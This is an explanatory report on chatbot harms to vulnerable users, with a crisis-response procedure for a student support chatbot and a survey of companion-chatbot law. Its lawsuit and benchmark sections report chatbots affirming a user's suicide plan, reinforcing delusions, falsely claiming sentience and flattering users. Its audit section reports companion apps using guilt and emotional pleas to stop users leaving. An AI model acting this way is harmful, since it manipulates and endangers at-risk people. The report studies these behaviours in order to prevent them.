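In February 2026, a judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. As of late 2026, no court appears to have tried the Raines' case or found OpenAI liable in it.

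Five of the first eight consolidated ChatGPT product liability cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One of them was Zane Shamblin, 23. When he indicated that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT allegedly called him "brother" and told him, "you did good", according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If the quotation is accurate, the reply was warm and affirmed his plan.

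Other cases involve delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after discussing his suspicions of her with ChatGPT. His estate claims that the chatbot contributed to his suicide, and a separate state case concerns whether it contributed to the killing. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling was procedural and did not decide what ChatGPT had done.

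Lawsuits continued through 2026. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026)). A man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. His lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him life was suffering.

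Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had sued in June. The eight states chiefly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims. They also allege that its models are sycophantic and imitate human emotion, and that this is evidence the company was trying to make users dependent.

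### What case reports can show

A transcript can show that a safeguard failed and how an ordinary conversation might lead to disaster. One well-documented failure is enough to justify a fix.

Case reports can't show how often such failures happen. The Human Line Project, which collects accounts of people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The plaintiffs' petition in the California cases puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 700 million in August 2025. We can't calculate a rate from these numbers because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many of the people in the documented cases would have become delusional anyway.

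The same uncertainty affects the lawsuits. OpenAI stresses that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and Habib's lawyers stress that he had no such history. Both are trying to establish what would have happened without the chatbot, which can't be learned from a transcript. Earlier suicidal thoughts wouldn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour, because a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

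*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of whom the researchers found through a support group. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Romantic declarations and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. These statements may have prolonged the conversations, or may have become more likely as the conversations went on.

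### How models respond in tests

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models from 14 providers in 125 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting. Each combination talked with 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. In 160 of the conversations, the patient faced one or more of four risks: suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. The risk often emerged gradually or indirectly.

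Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts, with at least three rating each one. The researchers merged the clinicians' ratings into a consensus and used it to check GPT-4o. GPT-4o matched the consensus on 94.2% of items and then scored the main test.

Most models were good at supportive conversation and at judging what response a risk called for. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. Models differed far more in risk exploration, meaning how well they asked about the danger, what was contributing to it and what might protect the person. Those scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 and averaged 79.9. A team that judged its chatbot by the warmth of its replies could easily miss poor risk exploration.

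Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score for handling risk, at 96.11, and the lowest score was 52.39. Telling models to behave like a therapist greatly helped some weak models, but lowered the score in 37 of 61 comparisons. Asking for more reasoning lowered it in 21 of 30. Developers therefore have to test the exact model, prompt and settings that students will use.

These scores measure what a model writes to a simulated patient in English, not whether a real person gets help. K-Bench also doesn't test responses to mania or delusions.

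In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead used 589 excerpts of real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and returned to the original transcript for the next test. GPT-5.1 scored the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

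| Source of the replies | Delusion-linked replies | Replies discouraging harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rarely reinforced delusions but hardly ever discouraged harm, so doing well on one measure doesn't show that a model will do well on the other. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions almost as rarely and discouraged harm far more often. Other models did badly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave delusion-linked replies 64.1% of the time.

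The first row overstates how much the newer models improved. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o scored 50.3% for delusion-linked replies when the researchers ran it again on the same conversations. They had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o's 50.3% with GPT-5.4's 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. Small differences between models mean little, because the scoring method agreed with human judgements only 77.9% of the time.

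A reply can also be good and bad at once. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared versions of ChatGPT, and one rater noted that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Another rater credited GPT-5 with calming a user's more delusional impulses and not claiming to be conscious. GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told a user to "stay with me".

Neither K-Bench nor DelusionEval tests mania as a separate condition. DelusionEval comes closest by checking whether a model tells users that their ideas have grand significance. That matters because a manic student may be elated, sleepless and full of plans that an enthusiastic chatbot will tend to encourage.

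### Deterioration over long conversations

Moore and colleagues also placed more of the original conversation before each test. With 350 additional messages, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already given such replies.

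The additional messages came from another chatbot, often GPT-4o, so a conversation with a newer model might never have reached that point. But the test may also understate the problem, because it left out the memory systems that many products use.

A safeguard may fail when a model treats a conversation as a story, and after hundreds of affectionate messages, almost anything can pass for part of one. A larger Qwen model, for example, wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that it was alive "within the narrative".

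A developer could therefore give the crisis check to a second model that reads only the user's messages, so that the story in the chatbot's earlier replies couldn't skew its assessment. This model should read many messages at a time, because hopelessness may build up without any single alarming sentence. Moore and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so developers would have to test it on their own long conversations.

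### A response procedure

Some laws now require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, but a student chatbot needs one anyway. The following procedure has six steps.

| Step | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Detect | A separate check looks for suicidal thoughts, plans, delusions and signs of mania, whatever the student's mood |
| Ask directly | "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If the answer is yes, the chatbot asks whether the student is in danger now and whether anyone is with them |
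| Drop the persona | Jokes, role-play and exercises stop. The chatbot says that it is an AI and can't keep the student safe by itself |
| Give local help | It asks where the student is, then gives the emergency number, a crisis line and the university's out-of-hours contact |
| Hand over | A named person on duty joins the chat or calls, and the chatbot stays until that person has replied |
| Follow up | A counsellor contacts the student the next day |

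Suicide-prevention training commonly teaches people to ask directly about suicide, which the weaker models in K-Bench did poorly. A student can answer yes to a vague question such as "Are you safe?" and move on.

The chatbot can drop the persona and still be warm. For example, it can say, "I'm glad you told me. I want to get a person to help you with this." It should also suspend its usual suggestion to take a break after 45 minutes.

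When a student expresses a delusion, the chatbot should neither agree with it nor try to argue the student out of it. If the delusion is about their neighbours, for example, the chatbot can say, "That sounds frightening. I don't see evidence that your neighbours are doing this. Have you been sleeping?" It should then encourage the student to contact someone they trust, and check whether they are thinking of harming themselves or the neighbours.

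General-purpose chatbots rarely complete the last two steps. Vowels and colleagues note that they usually can't verify who or where a user is, contact the right service, or confirm that the person received support. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it hoped to make emergency services easier to reach from ChatGPT. Metz reports that the company later let parents receive alerts when the chatbot flags a teenager as possibly in distress. This is a form of handover, but it helps only if the parent sees the alert and responds well, and it does nothing for an adult living alone.

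A university can do better because it has counsellors, but it must first decide how much identifying information to collect. The login in the specification above confirms only that a student is 18 or over, so the chatbot can't send help to a student who won't give a name and location. The university could record every student's identity in case of emergency, but some students would then stop confiding in the chatbot. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a name and phone number during the crisis and explain who will see them. The counselling service, not the chatbot, should keep the record needed for follow-up.

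The university also has to staff the service, as the Therabot researchers did during their trial. If nobody is on duty overnight, the chatbot must tell the student so and connect them to a crisis line that is open.

### False alarms among a million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users a week and 0.15% of them are at risk of suicide. OpenAI gave this share for ChatGPT in October 2025, but it is only a starting assumption for any other product. Suppose also that the chatbot uses a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so it flags 90% of the people at risk and 1% of everyone else.

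| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the flagged users are at risk, even though the detector is decent. Users who are not at risk outnumber the others so heavily that even a 1% error rate among them produces thousands of false alarms. If 1% of users were at risk, which is more plausible for a service that distressed students seek out, nearly half of the alarms would be correct.

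The detector's specificity must also hold over a user's whole week of messages. If it checks each message separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, someone who sends 50 harmless messages that week has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

The detector also cannot predict who will attempt suicide. Vowels and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians predict this better than chance, but that no available method is precise enough to make predictions about individuals. The clinicians in K-Bench who read the same transcript gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. A detector can realistically find people who are talking about suicide, so that someone can ask them about it.

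Missing a crisis can lead to a death, while the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A direct question may cause a moment's awkwardness, but an unnecessary police visit could be frightening or dangerous and could teach the student never to mention despair again. The team should therefore make the first response gentle and harmless enough to use often, and reserve forceful responses for people in immediate danger.

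Suppose the chatbot asks all 11,335 flagged users directly whether they are thinking about suicide. If 80% of those at risk and 2% of the others say yes, a person needs to speak to about 1,280 users, 84% of whom will be at risk. At ten minutes each, these conversations take 213 hours a week, which requires between five and six full-time staff. Speaking to all the flagged users would require 47 full-time staff.

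The drawback of this saving is that 270 people at risk deny it when the chatbot asks, so they don't reach a person. The chatbot should still give the crisis line to everyone who says no, and ask again if they return to the subject. The detector also misses 150 people at risk, so the chatbot never asks them. A "Talk to a person" button that is always on the screen gives them a way to get help even if the detector misses them.

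## Meeting the law on emotional and companion chatbots

A university that offers its support chatbot in several countries has to comply with several kinds of law. American states regulate companion chatbots mainly to protect minors and people in crisis. The European Union relies on a general AI law, while China has rules specifically on emotional dependence. Many of these rules are new or have not yet taken effect.

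| Law | Main duties apply from | Whom it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | February 2025 for its first bans, August 2026 for AI notices | All users |
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards minors and older people |
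| New York's S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s |
| California's SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 | Under-18s |

### The twelve state laws

Twelve American states had companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer suicidal users to help.

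Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. A plain student chatbot might fall outside the narrower definition but still come under Colorado's law. Nearly all the states exempt business uses such as customer service.

Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* reports that California's SB 243 allows private lawsuits, while only the attorney general can enforce New York's companion law.

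A provider can be sued even where no chatbot law applies. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on general consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they assessed the safety of their companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

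### Do not manipulate

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and the same harm threshold applies. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

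That threshold leaves a large gap for emotional products. If a companion pleads "I'd be lonely too if you went now" and the user stays for another half hour, nobody has suffered significant harm. Months of such evenings might do real harm, and the Act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time. But a regulator would have to link the harm to the technique, and the average effects on loneliness in the trials described earlier were small. The parallel ban covers only listed vulnerabilities, and loneliness isn't one of them, so it may not protect a lonely, healthy adult.

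European consumer law fills part of the gap because it prohibits unfair practices that distort consumers' economic decisions, even without significant harm. The European Commission's guidance treats continuing to use a service as such a decision, so a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving could break consumer law even if the AI Act allows it. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not close the gap. They raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but the additions concern sexual images.

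China regulates services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), is a full Japanese translation of the rules. Article 8 prohibits catering excessively to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and harm their real relationships. It also prohibits using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their interests.

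Translators disagree about whether a regulator must show harm to relationships. City-Yuwa's translation requires both dependence and that harm, while Just Security's requires only one of them. Article 10 is stricter in one respect, because it forbids providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service, even if no one is harmed. Article 19 requires the service to stop when a user asks to leave, and forbids prolonging the interaction to keep the user there. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay is therefore much easier to challenge in China than in Europe.

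American law has no equivalent general ban for adults, as Just Security points out. The state rules on emotional manipulation mostly protect minors.

### Say that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, so the student chatbot's opening message should meet this requirement. The Digital Omnibus gave existing systems extra time only to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

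New York's companion law requires a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. SB 243 requires the notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Washington's law also requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states apply this rule only when the user is a minor.

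China requires providers to tell users that the service is an AI and to give them a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. If the provider detects signs of excessive dependence, it must also show a prominent warning, such as a pop-up. The university plans to suggest a break after 45 minutes, and could meet the two-hour rule with a small change to that plan.

### Protect minors

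New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The official text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve kinds of feature that operators may not provide to under-18s. Some are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide, producing sexually explicit material or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret. Others concern ordinary warmth:

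- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or experiences human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unsolicited questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response
- using personal or health information that the user disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session

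The law covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in conversation, even if it isn't sold as a companion. It exempts customer service and research or technical tools, but only if they can't discuss anything else. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

Operators must treat each user as a minor until they have established by an acceptable method that the user is an adult. They can take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Until the attorney general's rules take effect, operators must offer more than one method, including one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The university would therefore need to offer an alternative to its login check.

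California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, is less absolute. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it has emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance for emotional support or using disproportionate praise. Operators must also limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

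SB 1119 also removes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors, such as break reminders every three hours. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacements start on 1 July 2027. The text therefore appears to leave a six-month gap, during which a careful provider would keep the old protections in place.

SB 1119 exempts chatbots that colleges offer exclusively for use in educational settings. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a student uses one for emotional support in their bedroom.

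China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors, and requires parental consent before children under 14 can use other human-like services. Providers must also offer a mode for minors with time limits and alerts for guardians.

### Respond to a crisis

The twelve state laws are most alike on crisis protocols, which several extend to eating disorders or violence towards others. Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information, so repeating the same referral would not be enough.

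From July 2027, California will require more than a referral when an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

China requires providers to collect details at registration, such as a user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and call that contact. The university's plan to ask for contact details only during a crisis would probably not comply in China. The EU's AI Act does not specifically require providers to run a crisis protocol.

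### Do not pose as a clinician

A support chatbot can legally count as a medical device because of what its maker claims it does. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at whether a product's intended use is to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The maker's advertising is evidence of intended use. The agency generally does not enforce device rules against low-risk wellness products, such as software for relaxation or managing everyday stress.

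If the university advertises its chatbot as a way to cope with exam nerves, it can probably rely on the wellness policy. If it instead advertises the same chatbot as a treatment for depression and quotes a fall in PHQ-9 scores, it is describing a medical device. Using positive trial results in marketing can therefore bring new legal duties. When FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any.

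Illinois regulates therapy services regardless of how the FDA treats the software. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions independently or detect clients' emotions. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

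The Act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A chatbot that explains a breathing exercise may qualify, but one that works through a student's trauma week after week probably doesn't. Opening with "I'm not a therapist" would help less if the chatbot then behaved like one.

Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws specifically on mental health chatbots, beginning with those of Nevada, Utah and Illinois. California's SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated both as a medical device and under federal health privacy law.

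### Protect emotional data

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It therefore does not apply to a university chatbot that recognises sadness in typed words, but it could apply to a voice version that detects sadness from a trembling tone. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly and excludes general monitoring of wellbeing from it.

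Outside those settings, organisations that use biometric emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still protects confessions that users type to a chatbot. Information about a person's mental health is a special category of data, which a company may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age checks.

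In China, users can copy and delete their chat histories, and providers need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive conversations. American protection is patchier, because federal health privacy law usually doesn't cover consumer chatbots. But the FTC can act against companies that break their promises, and in 2023 it ordered the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers.

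### Objections to the new rules

Critics of S9051B object most often to its vague wording. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Levy, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites her organisation's example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. The law also applies to features that produce such output "at any point", so one bad reply might be enough for a violation.

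The attorney general can issue rules to clarify the law, but also to prohibit more features. California's wording is better on this point. "Disproportionate" praise is still a matter of judgement, but a provider that tested its chatbot carefully could defend an isolated mistake.

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that New York's vague language also threatens free speech. The ban on personal opinions seems more vulnerable to this challenge than a duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, because it restricts what the chatbot can express. Supporters can reply that the state is regulating the design of a product for children. Courts have not resolved the question. In 2025, the judge in the Garcia case declined, at an early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was protected speech, and the parties later settled.

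Another objection is that strict rules will deprive young people of useful support. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (ITIF, 2025), from a technology think tank, argues that companions can offer tutoring without judgement and a safe place to explore one's personality. *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026), from an industry association, asked New York to protect only children under 13, to avoid restricting teenagers' access to information.

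Users can lose personas they are attached to. In China, the two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, announced in early July that they would shut down the personas users had created, some modelled on dead relatives, with about ten days' notice. General assistants stayed online, although people can become attached to those too.

But a chatbot can give a teenager information and acknowledge their distress without claiming to love them. In the British trial of five levels of relationship-seeking, friendlier versions did not improve adults' emotional health more than colder ones did. This suggests that users would lose little from a ban on simulated affection, although nobody has repeated the trial with teenagers. New York's limit on memory is harder to defend. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that if a child mentions a peanut allergy one day, the chatbot might not be allowed to use that information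 the next day to warn them about a chocolate bar.

### A 16-year-old's nightly conversations

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a general assistant for 90 minutes every night because her parents are separating. One evening the assistant greets her with "I missed you. Are you still sad about your parents' argument?" The table applies if the date is after 1 July 2027, the provider knows her age and no parent has changed the settings.

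| Issue | New York | California | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the law cover a general assistant? | Yes, under S9051B | Probably, if it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Yes |
| "I missed you" | Prohibited | The provider must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Not banned in itself |
| Recalling the argument | Prohibited | Allowed at 16 if the provider has effective safety controls on memory | Allowed with a valid legal basis |
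| 90 minutes of use | No time limit | The session ends after an hour | No time limit |
| A suicidal message | Protocol required if the assistant also meets the older law's definition of a companion | Referral, and more if the threat is credible and imminent | No specific duty in the AI Act |

If a New York court counted each night's greeting as one violation, 30 nights could cost the provider up to $750,000. In California, 30 negligent violations could cost $150,000. In the EU, a regulator would have to show that the greeting was an unfair commercial practice or met the AI Act's harm threshold.

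Complying with one of New York's two laws may also take a provider outside the scope of the other. According to The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the older law covers only systems that remember users, ask unsolicited emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue. If a provider removes those features for minors to comply with S9051B, its assistant might no longer count as a companion, and the provider might no longer be legally required to have a crisis protocol. The provider should keep the protocol anyway.

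Memory creates another difficulty. If the girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Tuesday, S9051B appears to stop the assistant from using that information on Wednesday, because the text has no safety exception. California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe. In New York, the provider should have a person follow up on Tuesday's message, and it should ask the attorney general for a rule that permits safety notes.

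The greeting is easy to fix. The assistant could open with "I'm an AI. What would you like to talk about?" If the girl says she feels alone, it could answer, "That sounds lonely. Is there an adult you trust who you could tell?" This responds to what she said without claiming to have feelings or be her friend, so it should be acceptable in all three places.

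## Monitoring and withdrawing a released chatbot

A support chatbot that passed its tests in September may write differently by March, because the developer of its underlying model has updated the model or because students use the chatbot in ways nobody tested. The team has to keep checking what the chatbot writes and how its users are doing, and needs a plan for switching it off. Outsiders can check what a chatbot writes without seeing the provider's data.

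### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion, and then send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two coders looked for six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
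- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving hurts the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint

The coders found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, the wellbeing app. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote the users' side. The apps' replies were real, and they came after only four exchanges, so the tactics don't require a long relationship.

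To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies as if it came from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

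| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't given an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
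| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the plain farewell, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". Anger was linked to sending more messages but not to staying longer, so angry participants were probably telling Jessie off. About a third of those who wrote back after Jessie grabbed their arm reacted negatively, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?" Others were being polite. Of the people who kept writing after a tactic, 75% repeated that they were leaving.

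The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about time because participants rated their feelings after chatting, and those who stayed may have inferred from staying that they were curious. The participants were also paid and didn't already know Jessie, and even the strongest tactic kept them chatting for only about 80 extra seconds. Nobody has measured how such replies affect someone who hears them every night for a year.

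The "one more thing" tactic kept people chatting longest and did not make them significantly more likely to say they would quit. A company that tracked only usage and cancellations would see no reason to remove it. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether companies wrote these tactics into their prompts or the models learned them in training, but an audit catches them either way.

### Repeating the audit

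A team can run the same audit on its own chatbot after every model update. It should write fixed scripts, use a new account for each conversation, and record the date and model version. The published audit stopped after four exchanges, so the team should add some long conversations with the chatbot's memory switched on.

The coding scheme needs to define each tactic and give examples of replies that only resemble one, such as "Before you go, here is the crisis line." The coders shouldn't know which version of the chatbot wrote a reply. In the published audit, two of the authors coded the replies, and the analysis left out those they disagreed on. A third person should settle disagreements instead, since the disputed replies may be the ones that use a tactic subtly.

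Two coders can agree often by chance, especially if most replies are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder marks 56 of 200 replies as manipulative, and they agree on 188 of the 200, or 94%. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.28 × 0.28 of the replies and both say no to 0.72 × 0.72, so they would agree on about 60%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.85, which is good. If kappa were below about 0.6, the team should rewrite its definitions before trusting the rates.

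A rate p from n replies has a 95% range of roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Character.AI's 26.5%, that gives 20% to 33%. Replika's range is 25% to 37%, so the audit doesn't establish which of the two was worse, but both clearly differ from PolyBuzz. Flourish had no failures in 200 replies, but its true rate could still be up to about 1.5%. All these ranges are somewhat too narrow if several replies came from the same character.

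### What providers' logs show

An audit tests a chatbot with scripted users, and only the provider can see what happens with real ones. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, mostly from late 2024. Each classifier was a language model prompted with a question, such as whether the user seemed lonely or the chatbot had used a pet name.

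The team followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of them rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use stayed level or declined over time for most users but increased for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in those people's lives caused the increase. They also studied only English conversations, and people talking aloud had triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as people typing.

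Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations and classified 2.9% as emotional or personal. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Users' language became slightly more positive during these conversations, but people often begin by describing a problem, so this shift could happen even if the chatbot didn't help.

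The study counted conversations, not people, so its low percentages are easy to misread. If 29 of 1,000 conversations are emotional, 29 people could have had one each, or one person could have had all 29. Anthropic says this made emotional dependency difficult to study.

A later Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It searched for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

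Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems.

The grades were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could detect regret only when a user expressed it in the same chat. It would miss someone who sent a message Claude had drafted, lost a friend and never mentioned it again.

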